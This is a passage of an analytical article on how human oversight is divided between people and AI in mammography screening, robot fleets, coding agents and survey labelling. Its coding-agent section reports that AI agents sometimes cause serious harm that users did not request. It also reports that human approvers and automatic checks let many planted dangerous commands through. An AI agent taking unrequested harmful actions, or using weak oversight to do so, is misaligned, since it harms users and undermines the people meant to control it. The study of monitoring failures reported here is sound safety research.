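Besides determining who got a second reading, the AI gave radiologists a risk score that they saw while reading. For scores of 8 and above, they first read the images without marks and could then turn on marks that highlighted suspicious areas. They had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false positive. Lång and colleagues intended the score to make readers quicker to dismiss doubtful findings when risk was low and slower when it was high.

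The trial therefore compares two complete procedures and does not isolate the effect of reallocating readings. But under MASAI's rule, no mammogram gets more readings than it would under double reading, and more than nine in ten get one fewer. Removing readings is unlikely to increase detection, unless a lighter workload makes radiologists more attentive. The additional cancers must then come mainly from the scores and marks, or from chance, and this gain may hide a small loss from removing second readings.

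That loss was probably small. The single-read mammograms contained about 15% of the cancers found in the first 40,000 women. If second readings add cancers in the same proportion, dropping them for this group meant missing about 15% of 0.44 per 1,000, or three to four cancers in the whole AI group. The true figure could be higher, since both the program and the first reader may miss a subtle tumour.

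Other studies fit this explanation. Hernström and colleagues describe a Spanish study in which two radiologists read every mammogram with AI support, so the number of readings didn't fall. They detected 8.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 among matched women from earlier years, an increase similar to MASAI's for the same age group. But in the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists read without seeing the AI's results, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Mammograms above a set risk score went to the consensus meeting even if the readers had cleared them. Replacing one of the two readers with the AI raised detection by only about 4%. The studies used different software and populations, so the contrast is only suggestive.

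A third group in MASAI could have separated the effect of using the score to assign readings from the effect of showing radiologists the score and marks. In that group, the score would have determined the number of readings, but radiologists would have seen neither the score nor the marks.

### Readings saved and hours saved

MASAI counted readings, including those at consensus meetings, but did not measure reading time. Lång and colleagues estimate that using AI saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's work across the first 80,000 women screened, assuming 50 readings an hour in both groups. At that rate, AI saved about 970 hours over the whole trial.

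The assumption is generous, because the skipped readings were all of mammograms with low or intermediate scores, which are probably quicker to read. But the error can't be very large, since so few women had a score of 10. Excluding consensus meetings, the rule saves 46% of reading time if all mammograms take equally long, and 41% if those with a score of 10 take three times as long as the others. Looking at the marks also takes time, while knowing that the risk is low may speed up a reading, so the net effect can only be found by timing the readings.

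### One programme, one program

All the readings took place at one unit in Malmö, with one make of X-ray machine and one version of one AI system. In an expert reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez lists these limits and adds that the trial did not assess long-term outcomes or cost-effectiveness.

Lång and colleagues accept that the choice of software and machine matters, but expect it to matter less than differences between radiologists. Newer software might do better than the version used in MASAI. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* found that the MASAI version gave 87.1% of screen-detected cancers in Norway a score of 10, while a newer version gave 93.5% that score. Under MASAI's rule, the newer version would have sent more of the women with these cancers to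 two readers. The share of interval cancers that scored 10 hardly changed (45.0% and 44.5%).

The radiologists' experience is a more serious concern. Fourteen of the 16 had more than five years in breast imaging, and only those with more than two years were allowed to read alone. That restriction excluded one person, so it probably didn't distort the comparison, but a unit with many beginners can't assume the same results. The American radiologist Amy Patel raises this point in Hall's article and adds that US mammograms typically get only one reading, so there is no second reading to eliminate.

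Radiologists may also read differently as they get used to the AI. After the first 80,000 women, screening had found 20% more cancers in the AI group than in the control group, and by the end of the trial it had found 29% more. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists had learned to use the system and perhaps to trust it more, although chance could also explain the rise. More trust helps only when the AI is right. Radiologists in the trial recalled 38.9% of the women the AI rated as extra-high risk, so they were not simply following it. Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance could grow with time, and clinicians in other settings have failed to override an AI when it was wrong.

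### CoDoC, a rule learned from past cases

MASAI used a threshold fixed in advance, whereas CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) learns from past cases when to rely on the AI and when to rely on the clinicians. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues published it in 2023 in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*. It is a form of learning to defer, the approach used for fraud alerts. CoDoC uses the AI's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis for each past case to estimate at which scores the AI has been more reliable than the clinicians. It defers cases with other scores to the clinicians.

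On past mammograms from a UK screening programme, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading with arbitration and missed the same share of cancers. It also reduced clinicians' workload by 66%, which is possible only if many mammograms get no human reading. In MASAI, by contrast, at least one radiologist read every woman's mammograms.

CoDoC's evaluation has the opposite strengths and weaknesses to MASAI's. The clinicians had given their opinions without the AI, so the gain comes from the allocation alone. But no clinician worked under the new rule, and Google DeepMind (2023) describes the setting as hypothetical. Radiologists, like fraud analysts, might perform differently once their mix of cases changed.

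### Prospective tests since 2023

Later prospective studies tested other systems and usually still had people read every mammogram. In the Scottish GEMINI study, two radiologists first read each mammogram without the AI. If they cleared a woman whom the AI would have recalled, two or three senior readers reviewed her mammogram with the suspicious areas marked. A researcher timed this extra review with a stopwatch (*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings*). GEMINI adds review where the AI and the radiologists disagree, as in the rechecking of document labels, while MASAI reduces it where the risk looks low.

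In England, researchers from Google, several universities and the National Health Service tested an AI as a replacement for the second reader. In a simulation, this reduced reading time by 32% and raised detection by 17.7%, according to a summary by the Institut national du cancer (2026). When the researchers connected the system to live screening to test its technical feasibility, they had to reset the threshold because the scores were distributed differently from those in the historical data. CoDoC would face the same difficulty, since its rule also depends on what a given score meant in past data.

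Replacing a reader with AI can also increase the work of arbitration. Digital Health (2026) reports that a third expert had to settle disagreements more often between the AI and a radiologist than between two radiologists. Roy, Sossavi and Molière, in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, conclude from a meta-analysis that triage rules like MASAI's consistently halved the workload without reducing detection, whereas replacing the second reader may simply move the work to arbitration. In MASAI, 3.8% of screenings in the AI group went to a consensus meeting, compared with 3.7% under double reading.

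## Robots and software agents that call for human help

A robot or software agent works through a task in steps, and each action determines the situation it faces next, whereas a radiologist's decision about one mammogram doesn't change what the next one looks like. If a robot picks up a ring crookedly, the ring will still be crooked when the robot tries to slide it over a peg. Correcting the grip before then takes a few movements and may avoid having to start over.

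Suppose a task has 100 steps and a mistake at any of them ruins the attempt. A robot fails 7% of the time at each of ten difficult steps and 0.3% of the time at each of the others, so it completes 37% of its attempts. If a person who never errs takes over for ten steps, the success rate rises to about 41% when the steps are chosen at random and to 76% when they are the ten difficult ones.

Calling for help also takes up time in two ways that hardly arise with a queue of documents. The robot gets nothing done while it waits, and a person called away from other work needs time to understand what the robot is doing, then more time to resume their own work. A budget that counts only corrections omits this lost time.

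### ThriftyDAgger's two reasons to ask

Many robots learn by imitating human demonstrations. Skilled demonstrators rarely make the mistakes a robot makes, so their demonstrations don't show how to recover from them. In a family of methods called DAgger (dataset aggregation), people also supply the right actions for situations the robot has reached by itself. One intervention can then both rescue the current attempt and provide training data.

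Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, define the burden on the person as

burden = *C*·(*L* + *I*)

where *C* is the number of interventions per attempt, *I* is the average number of actions the person takes in each, and *L* is the time lost in switching to the robot and back, measured in actions. If *L* is 20, ten interventions of 5 actions have a burden of 250. Two interventions of 25 actions have a burden of only 90, although the person takes 50 actions either way.

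ThriftyDAgger works as follows:

1. The program trains several copies of the robot's policy (its rule for choosing actions) on different samples of the demonstrations.
2. At each step, it measures how much the copies' proposed actions differ. A large difference means that the state is unfamiliar.
3. It also estimates the probability that the robot will reach its goal from this state. The risk is 1 minus this estimate.
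4. If either novelty or risk is above its threshold, the robot stops and requests help.
5. The person keeps control until the robot's proposed action is close to the person's own and the risk has fallen below a second, lower threshold.
6. After each attempt, the program retrains the policy on the person's actions.

The risk test covers familiar states that demand precision, such as holding the ring just above the peg. The lower threshold for handing back control makes interventions longer but fewer. Without it, the robot might ask for help again a moment later.

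The user chooses a target rate of interventions, which was 1% of steps in the experiments. The program sets the novelty threshold so that 1% of the states visited so far exceed it, and sets the risk threshold the same way. Because either test can trigger a request, the total can be up to twice the target. In the main experiment, novelty triggered requests at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%.

### Fewer interruptions but longer ones

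In that experiment, a simulated robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. The table compares ThriftyDAgger with simple imitation and three earlier methods. The counts are averages over successful attempts during training, and the last two columns give results after training.

| Method | Who starts an intervention | Interventions per attempt | Human actions per attempt | Success alone | Success with help |
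|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | Nobody | – | – | 24 of 100 | – |
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 |
| HG-DAgger | Person | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

ThriftyDAgger interrupted people least often but required the most work from them. Whether it reduced their total burden depends on *L*, the length of a switch. By the burden formula, it burdened people less than SafeDAgger if a switch took longer than about 8 actions, but less than LazyDAgger only if a switch took longer than about 52. That would be a long switch, since an attempt lasted at most 175 actions.

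The extra human actions also served as extra training data, so the comparison of success rates is uneven. But the amount of data can't be the whole explanation. A version without the novelty test used 35.1 human actions per attempt and succeeded without human help in 49 of 100 trials, and a version without the risk test did equally well with only 7.8 human actions per attempt.

Hoque and colleagues also asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks per session and the players found 33 pairs. With LazyDAgger, the next best method, the robots completed 5.1 tasks and the players found 20.9 pairs.

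The game gives a rough measure of how much interruptions disrupt other work. ThriftyDAgger left players about 171 of each session's 350 steps for the game, and LazyDAgger left about 131. Players had 31% more time with ThriftyDAgger but found 58% more pairs, or about 21% more per free step, possibly because it interrupted them 8 times instead of 10 and left longer stretches for remembering cards. With only ten players, this evidence is suggestive at best. HG-DAgger left no time for the game, because players had to watch all three robots to decide when to step in.

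### Fleet-DAgger and return on human effort

With 100 robots and ten people, several robots may need help at once. In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) propose a family of methods that give every robot a priority score and send free people to the robots with the highest scores. Each person stays with a robot for a minimum time, to limit switching. Robots with a score of zero get no help, even if someone is free.

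Their own scoring rule ranks stuck robots first, then those in unfamiliar states, then those likely to get stuck soon. But at the start of training, stuck robots have to wait, because the policy is still so poor that they would soon get stuck again. People demonstrate good actions instead.

To compare rules, they define

return on human effort = (*M*/*N*) · (total reward) / (1 + total human time)

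where *M* is the number of people and *N* the number of robots. In the experiments, each completed task earned a reward of 1, and one unit of human time was 100 steps. The table applies the formula to three invented fleets, each with 100 robots and ten people.

| Fleet | Tasks completed | Steps of human help | Return on human effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 20,000 | 0.1 × 800/201 = 0.40 |
| B | 600 | 10,000 | 0.1 × 600/101 = 0.59 |
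| C | 50 | 0 | 0.1 × 50/1 = 5.00 |

Fleet B uses people's time better than fleet A, but a warehouse manager with 800 orders to fill would still prefer A. The ratio becomes misleading when people help very little, as in fleet C, so a company should read it alongside the number of completed tasks. The formula also leaves out *L*, because Fleet-DAgger assumes that people can switch between robots instantly and always know what is going on.

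In the main tests, 100 simulated robots worked for 10,000 steps on one of three tasks: walking on two legs, walking on four, or turning a cube in a robotic hand. The ten supervisors were also programs, already trained to do the task well. The new rule's return on human effort was up to 8.8 times that of the rules it was compared with.

The comparison with random allocation, under which robots received about the same amount of help, is less favorable. To test how much the robots had learned, Hoque and colleagues ran each fleet for another 10,000 steps after training, during which supervisors only reset stuck robots.

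| Task | Tasks completed after random allocation | After the new rule | With the supervisor's own policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 746 | 771 | 894 |
| Four-legged walking | 207 | 257 | 293 |
| Turning a cube | 7,360 | 6,033 | 21,609 |

In two-legged walking, the difference is within the variation between runs. In the cube task, the robots learned more under random allocation, possibly because the new rule sent supervisors to robots that had dropped the cube, and resetting a robot provides no training data. Here too, the best choice for repairing errors may not be the best for learning.

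The number of supervisors matters as much as the rule for assigning them to robots. Resetting a robot took five steps, so one supervisor could do at most 2,000 resets in 10,000 steps. With 100 robots, that supervisor could keep up only if the average robot got stuck less than once every 500 steps. When Hoque and colleagues tried a single supervisor, the robots failed faster than the supervisor could reset them, and idle time became very long. Increasing the number of supervisors from 25 to 50 changed little.

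They also ran a physical test, in which two of the researchers helped four robot arms push a cube to a target. The new rule did only slightly better, partly because of the novelty score. When two pushes are equally good, people sometimes choose one and sometimes the other, so copies of the policy trained on their choices disagree. The robot then appears to need help even though either push would work.

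### Newer robot studies still have people watching

Hoque and colleagues argued in both papers that people can't watch large fleets and decide for themselves when to step in. Several robot studies from 2026 still have people watch the robots and make that decision. *Physical AI*, a survey from the same year, cautions that when robots request help instead, the results depend on how accurate their estimates are.

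*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) studies learning across 96 robots. In one of its methods, operators watch the robots and take over when necessary. Their actions train one policy per task, which all the robots share. The program discards the beginning of each takeover before training, presumably because the operator is still getting oriented.

*Robots that Collaborate* (2026) reports that, across four tasks for pairs of robots, operators spent between 7.8% and 12.5% of each correction run actively correcting, mostly in difficult phases such as spreading a tablecloth. On the task with the most correction, that was about 14 seconds out of 114. If the operator has to watch the whole run, 24 such runs take about 45 minutes of attention for less than 6 minutes of correction, so a budget that counts only corrections would leave out most of the operator's time.

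In *I3L* (2026), three operators trained a robot arm to hang up mugs over three rounds of 25 attempts each. The cumulative share of time under human control fell for all three, from 16.1% to 11.8%, from 34.6% to 19.9%, and from 16.4% to 14.7%. The robot probably improved, but the share would also fall if the operators had grown more patient. Having someone judge the attempts without knowing which round they came from would settle the question.

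### When a software agent should buy help

A software agent can get help from a person, a database or a stronger model. Kiyani and colleagues consider a request worthwhile only if help would improve the result. In three of their four applications, help counts as useful only if the agent's own answer is wrong and its answer with help is right. The missed-help rate is the share of tasks where help would be useful that the agent does alone. The agent should make as few requests as possible while keeping this rate below a chosen limit.

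The threshold rule from the section on AI assistants, which requests help when help is likely enough to be useful, is provably the best policy. For example, an agent might have 1,000 tasks, and help would be useful on 200 of them.

| Group of tasks | Number of tasks | Chance that help is useful | Tasks where help is useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 150 | 80% | 120 |
| Second | 200 | 30% | 60 |
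| Third | 650 | 3% | 20 |

With a limit of 10%, the agent is allowed to miss 20 useful requests. It should therefore ask for help on the first two groups, which takes 350 requests, and handle the third on its own. As in a review queue, being unsure is not enough reason for the agent to ask for help when the helper would be just as unsure.

In practice, the program has to estimate these probabilities, and it learns whether help was useful only when the agent asked for it. The agent therefore makes occasional random requests to provide data on tasks where it would not otherwise ask. The resulting guarantee is weak for small numbers of tasks. With a 5% chance of a random request and 1,000 tasks where help would be useful, the allowance for chance is so large that nothing is guaranteed. With 100,000 such tasks, the allowance falls to about 9 percentage points.

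The program did better in experiments than it was guaranteed to. The experiments covered medical diagnosis, questions about tables, household plans and difficult mathematics problems, each with three language models. Each model first decided for itself when to ask for help, and the program then tried to match its missed-help rate with fewer requests. When the program learned from a numerical representation of each task, it needed fewer requests in all 12 combinations of task and model. When it used only the model's stated confidence, it sometimes made more requests than the model did by itself.

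The help in these tests came from the datasets or a stronger model, not from people, and every request counted equally against the agent. The rule for useful help treats a request that turns a right answer into a wrong one the same as one that changes nothing. The agent decides only once per task whether to ask for help, after drafting an answer, so the experiments don't show when to interrupt a long sequence of actions.

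### How often users step in on coding agents

Coding agents edit files and run commands for a programmer, often for many steps at a time. By default, an agent may stop to ask for permission before each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that a user then can't start a large task and walk away.

Under the burden formula, interruptions add up quickly. If each switch of attention takes 30 seconds and each approval takes 5, a task with 100 permission prompts takes up about 58 minutes of the user's time. Spending five minutes reading a plan before the agent starts takes up five and a half minutes, including the switch, and a mistake in the plan is easiest to correct at that point. But approving a plan doesn't reveal mistakes the agent makes while carrying it out.

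Anthropic has published figures on both kinds of approval, and on interruptions, for its agent Claude Code. The first two rows below come from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and the others from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). A turn is the agent's work between a user's message and its next stop.

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approve | 97% |
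| Plans that users reject | 39% |
| Sessions with all actions approved automatically, newer users | about 20% |
| The same, users with 750 sessions | over 40% |
| Turns that users interrupt, after about 10 sessions | 5% |
| The same, more experienced users | about 9% |

Experienced users thus approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt more often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, since someone who checks each command in advance has little need to interrupt. But people who are still using the product after 750 sessions may have worked differently from the start.

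Users interrupt agents for reasons other than errors, so the interruption rate doesn't measure the error rate. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. Users made another 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because they already had enough help to continue alone. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these categories, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the underlying conversations by hand.

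Programmers want coding agents to stop less often but at better times. In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of developers said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. In the same survey, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Vendors appear to have done little to weigh these stops against the disruption they cause. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) surveyed public materials and found no deployed coding agent that documents a meaningful cost of interruption.

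### What a 97% approval rate can mean

If *p* is again the share of bad predictions, here bad actions, and *d* and *h* are the chances that a user rejects a bad or a good one, then

rejection rate = *p·d* + (1 − *p*)·*h*

One measured number can't determine three unknowns. Both groups of users in this invented example approve 97% of actions and reject no good ones.

| | Attentive users | Inattentive users |
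|---|---|---|
| Actions proposed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bad actions | 30 | 200 |
| Bad actions rejected | 30 | 30 |
| Bad actions among those approved | 0 of 970 | 170 of 970 |

An independent check of 100 approved actions would easily distinguish the groups because it would find no bad actions in the first and about 17 in the second. Another method is to plant actions known to be bad, which measures *d* directly.

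In a study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Users approve 97% of ordinary prompts, and the testers approved 86% of dangerous ones. Such a small drop when the danger is obvious is much stronger evidence of inattention than a high approval rate alone. However, the testers were not working on their own code and may have felt that nothing was at stake. Those who had already seen 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with the automatic check. The software developer Simon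 Willison accepts that constant prompts tire people out, but notes that the automatic check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

Fatigue is only one possible reason for a low *d*. OpenAI reports that users of its coding agent approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, because they are tired or lack the expertise. Fewer prompts would help a tired expert, but a beginner needs an explanation or someone else to ask. Comparing catch rates early in a session, before anyone is tired, would help separate the two causes.

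The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that many users read what they are asked to approve when there is less of it. But a plan can also prompt users to change their minds about what they want, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean that the agent made a mistake.

Later outcomes provide a check that doesn't depend on the user's attention at the time. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 6,000 sessions in which only 44% of agent-written code survived into the final version. Programmers may have discarded the rest because it was wrong or because they changed their plans.

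Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who uses each mode and for what work. Assigning the mode at random, as the MASAI trial did with mammogram readings, would remove that problem, but it wouldn't correct any errors by the language model that graded the harm.

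## Human labels that correct an average rather than single cases

Anthropic's comparison of harm in coding sessions relied on grades from a language model. If those grades overstate harm, the harm rates will be too high, and paying people to regrade every session would be expensive. But a company that only wants the rate can use a few hundred human labels to estimate how far off the grades are on average, without correcting each one. The same method works for the average answer to a survey question or an AI model's accuracy on a test.

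### The machine's average plus a correction

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many machine labels with a few human ones:

estimate = average machine label over all cases + average of (human label − machine label) over the checked cases

Suppose a shop has 10,000 product reviews and wants to know what share contain a complaint. A language model flags 3,200 of them, or 32%. An expert reads 400 reviews chosen at random. The model flagged 136 of these (34%), but the expert finds complaints in only 116 (29%), because the model flagged 30 reviews wrongly and missed 10 that contained complaints. The average difference is −20/400, or −5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 reviews is 27%.

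The expert's labels alone would have given an estimate of 29%. That is probably too high, because the sample happened to contain a larger share of flagged reviews than the whole collection (34% against 32%). The combined estimate corrects for this difference.

It is also more precise. If σ² is the variance of the differences and *n* the number of checked cases, the 95% margin of error is roughly

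1.96 · √(σ²/*n*)

The difference is zero for 360 of the 400 reviews, so σ² is 0.0975, while the variance of the expert's labels is 0.206. The margin is therefore 3.1 points, compared with 4.4 from the 400 expert labels alone. The shop would need about 845 human labels to get the same precision without the machine's predictions. To draw conclusions about all its customers rather than these 10,000 reviews, it would have to add a second term to the formula, because the reviews are themselves a sample. This would raise the margin to 3.2 points.

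Treating the model's labels as true would give a precise but wrong estimate of 32%, with a margin of 0.9 points. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that researchers who make the same mistake when planning a study will collect too few human labels.

The correction does not change the individual labels. If the model is wrong on 10% of the 10,000 reviews, about 960 labels are still wrong after the expert has fixed 40, and a customer whose complaint the model missed still gets no reply. PAC labels, by contrast, limit the share of wrong labels in the finished dataset.

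*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the predictions must not depend on the data used for the estimate. The shop could easily break this condition by training its model on the expert's 400 labels. The model would then fit those reviews unusually well, and the correction would be too small.

### How much weight to give the predictions

Suppose only 5% of reviews contain complaints and the model is wrong on 10%. The differences then vary about twice as much as the expert's labels, so using the predictions makes the estimate worse. To prevent this, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, give the predictions a weight λ:

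estimate = human average + λ · (machine average over all cases − machine average over the checked cases)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, which gives 29% + (32% − 34%) = 27% in the example. With λ = 0 it ignores the predictions and gives 29%. The best λ depends on how closely the machine labels track the human ones, and the program estimates it from the checked cases. Here it is about 0.74, which gives an estimate of 27.5% with a margin of 2.8 points. Poor predictions can make the original method's estimate worse. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* describes them as merely failing to help, which is true only of this tuned version.

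Survey statisticians had both formulas decades earlier. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the original method for averages is identical to an estimator published in 1976, and that the tuned version matches the generalised regression estimator. The 2023 paper names the older estimator, and the paper's own contribution is more in extending the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, using predictions from any program.

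### Why chance has to choose the sample

Each of the 400 reviews the expert read represents 25 in the collection, which is reasonable only if those 400 were chosen at random. Mozer attributes the method's validity to this random sampling, not to the quality of the model.

Suppose the model is wrong on 40% of 2,000 doubtful reviews and on 2.5% of the other 8,000. That makes 1,000 errors, and in both groups three quarters of them are again false alarms. If the expert reads 400 doubtful reviews, they find 160 errors, four times as many as in a random sample of the same size. Correcting these errors removes 120 false alarms and adds 40 missed complaints, which only lowers the flagged share from 32% to 31.2%, while the true share is 27%. Applying the average difference from these 400 reviews to the whole collection subtracts 20 points and gives 12%, which is even further from the true share.

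Even with a random sample, applying the same correction to two groups can also bias the comparison between them. Suppose a model scores essays from an experiment, and its scores are 8 points too high for the treated group and 2 points too high for the control group. A correction calculated from equal numbers of essays in each group subtracts 5 points from both averages, so the estimated treatment effect is still 6 points too high. Mozer shows that this bias equals the difference between the groups' average errors, and that collecting more labels doesn't reduce it. A separate correction for each group removes the bias, but each correction is then based on fewer labels.

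### Checking doubtful cases more often

The selection probabilities don't have to be equal, as long as the analyst knows them. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give each case its own probability π of a human check, higher where the model is uncertain. A case that nobody checks contributes its machine label to the average. A checked case contributes

machine label + (human label − machine label) / π

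As in the general version of ACT, a correction that had a 10% chance of being made counts ten times. On average each difference then counts once, so the estimate is unbiased even if the uncertainty scores are bad. Every case that might be wrong must have some chance of being checked, so a strict threshold doesn't work here.

The estimate is most precise when π is proportional to the square root of the expected squared error. For yes-or-no labels, that is the square root of the probability that the machine is wrong. In the example, √0.4 is four times √0.025, so doubtful reviews should have a 10% chance of a check and clear ones 2.5%. That comes to about 200 checks in each group, and these 400 checks give the same precision as 625 chosen uniformly at random.

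If π were proportional to the error probability itself rather than its square root, the advantage would disappear. Doubtful reviews would be 16 times as likely to be checked as clear ones (16% against 1%), the few errors found among the clear reviews would count 100 times each, and the estimate would be exactly as uncertain as with random checks. For yes-or-no labels, Zrnic and Candès start from a score proportional to the error probability, but then mix the resulting probabilities with uniform ones. In this example, an equal mix happens to give the best possible values, 10% for doubtful reviews and 2.5% for clear ones.

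Mixing also limits the damage when the model is confident and wrong. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) points out that uncertainty is hard to measure and that extreme sampling probabilities can make the estimate very unstable.

The table compares the ways of using 400 expert checks in the example.

| Reviews checked | How the shop calculates the share | Wrong labels repaired | Average estimate (true share 27%) |
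|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Averages the labels after repair | 40 | 31.8% |
| Random | Adds the average difference | 40 | 27% |
| Doubtful ones more often | Adds the weighted differences | 85 | 27% |
| Only doubtful ones | Averages the labels after repair | 160 | 31.2% |
| Only doubtful ones | Adds the average difference | 160 | 12% |

Active sampling corrects about half as many labels as reviewing only doubtful cases, but it gives an unbiased estimate. It therefore suits a shop that wants both to answer complaints and to know how common they are.

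### How many labels active sampling saved

Zrnic and Candès tested the method on datasets that were already labeled, hiding the labels and revealing only those the program selected. The table shows how many fewer labels the method needed for equally narrow confidence intervals.

| Quantity | Saved against human labels alone | Saved against random checks with predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Joe Biden's messaging after the 2020 election | over 85% | about 25% |
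| Approval of Donald Trump's messaging | over 70% | about 25% |
| Relation between age and income in California | about 80% | over 60% |
| Relation between two properties of proteins | over 75% | 20–25% |

For Biden's approval, most of the reduction in respondents came from using predictions. An estimate that would take 1,000 respondents with human answers alone would take about 200 if predictions were combined with answers from randomly chosen respondents, and about 150 if active sampling chose the respondents. In the income data, choosing whom to ask contributed much more.

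The savings don't account for the resources needed to produce the predictions. For the approval ratings, both from one survey, and for the income data, Zrnic and Candès trained the model on half of the data and counted only the labels used from the other half. That is fair for an organisation that has answers from earlier surveys, but one that starts with no data has to collect its training data too.

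With a model trained on only ten answers to the approval questions, sampling by the model's uncertainty did worse than random checks. The reported savings imply that it needed roughly a sixth more labels for Biden's approval. When the program retrained the model after every 100 new answers, active sampling needed about 30% fewer labels than random checks with the original model. Retraining improved the predictions as well as the sampling, so the 30% isn't due to the choice of respondents alone.

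### Dividing labels among several averages

A machine may predict the answers to some survey questions much better than others. In *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026) study how to divide human labels among the questions. Each question has an importance *w*, a cost per label *c*, and a remaining variance *A*, the variance of the difference between the human answer and λ times the machine's answer. With *n* labels, the variance of the question's estimated average is *A*/*n*. They aim to minimise the sum of *w·A*/*n* over all questions within the budget.

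One more label reduces a question's term by about *w·A*/*n*², at a cost of *c*. The budget is well spent when the reduction per unit of cost is the same for every question, since otherwise moving money from one question to another would help. Setting *w·A*/(*c·n*²) equal across questions gives

*n* proportional to √(*w·A*/*c*)

A question that is nine times as important should therefore get three times as many labels. A question whose labels cost four times as much should get half as many, which still doubles the spending on it.

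For example, two equally important questions with equal costs might share 400 labels and have remaining variances of 0.024 and 0.239, the lowest and highest values that Ye and colleagues found in a real survey. The labels are split in proportion to the square roots of the variances, 0.155 and 0.489, so the first question gets 96 labels and the second gets 304.

| Split | Variance, easy question | Variance, hard question | Sum |
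|---|---|---|---|
| 200 and 200 | 0.00012 | 0.00120 | 0.00132 |
| 96 and 304 | 0.00025 | 0.00079 | 0.00104 |

The square-root split lowers the sum of variances by 21% compared with an equal split. On a scale from 0 to 100, the hard question's margin falls from 6.8 points to 5.5, but the easy question's margin rises from 2.1 to 3.1. An organisation that needs the same precision on every question would instead allocate labels in proportion to *A*, though for these two questions that gives the same sum of variances as an equal split.

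### Learning which questions are hard

Nobody knows *A* before collecting human answers. Ye and colleagues estimate it during the survey:

1. The program collects three human answers per question, each paired with the machine's prediction for the same person.
2. For each question, it estimates λ and *A* from these pairs.
3. It adds a bonus to each estimate of *A*, which is larger for questions with few answers so far.
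4. It buys the next answer for the question with the highest *w*·(*A* + bonus)/(*c·n*²).
5. It updates that question's estimates and repeats the last two steps until the budget runs out.

The bonus protects against unrepresentative early answers. If the first three people happen to agree on a controversial question, its estimated *A* is close to zero, and without the bonus the program might not return to it for a long time.

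In a simulation with 100 questions and budgets of 1,000 to 2,000 labels, this allocation matched the error of an equal split with 17.9% to 22.7% fewer labels. Both methods used the machine's predictions, so the saving comes from the allocation alone.

The real survey had 68 questions and more than 2,000 respondents, and the language model GPT-4.1-mini predicted each person's answers from a personal profile. The program drew answers from the completed survey instead of interviewing people adaptively. With 2,000 or more labels, it saved only 2.5% to 4.5% compared with splitting the labels equally across questions. Below about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question, the equal split was more accurate.

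### Why the real survey gained so little

With equal weights and costs, a short calculation gives the largest saving that any allocation could achieve. An equal split of *B* labels among *Q* questions gives a total variance of *Q*·ΣA/*B*, and the best split gives (Σ√A)²/*B*. The best split therefore needs fewer labels by a share of

(variance of √*A* across questions) / (mean of *A*)

The largest possible saving is 21% for the two questions above, and it would be zero if all questions were equally hard. In the simulation, the equal split's total was 36.4% above the best possible, so perfect knowledge of *A* would have saved about 27% of the labels. In the survey, the total was about 10% above the best possible, so the saving could be at most 9%. The program saved 22.7% in the simulation and 4.5% in the survey, 4 to 5 points below the maximum in both cases, so nearly all of the difference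 between the two results comes from the difference in the maximum saving.

The survey's questions were more alike than the simulation's. Their remaining variances differed at most tenfold, while the variance of human answers in the simulation could differ more than fiftyfold, even before counting differences in the quality of the predictions. Ye and colleagues scaled all survey answers to between 0 and 1, which caps the variance at 0.25, so no question could be much harder than the hardest one they had.

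The language model also did little to distinguish the questions. It gave every respondent the same answer on 21 of the 68 questions, and on another five its answers tended to run opposite to people's. The best λ is zero for all 26 of these questions. If the researchers had known only how much human answers varied, and had divided the labels without using the model, the best total would have been only 0.24% higher.

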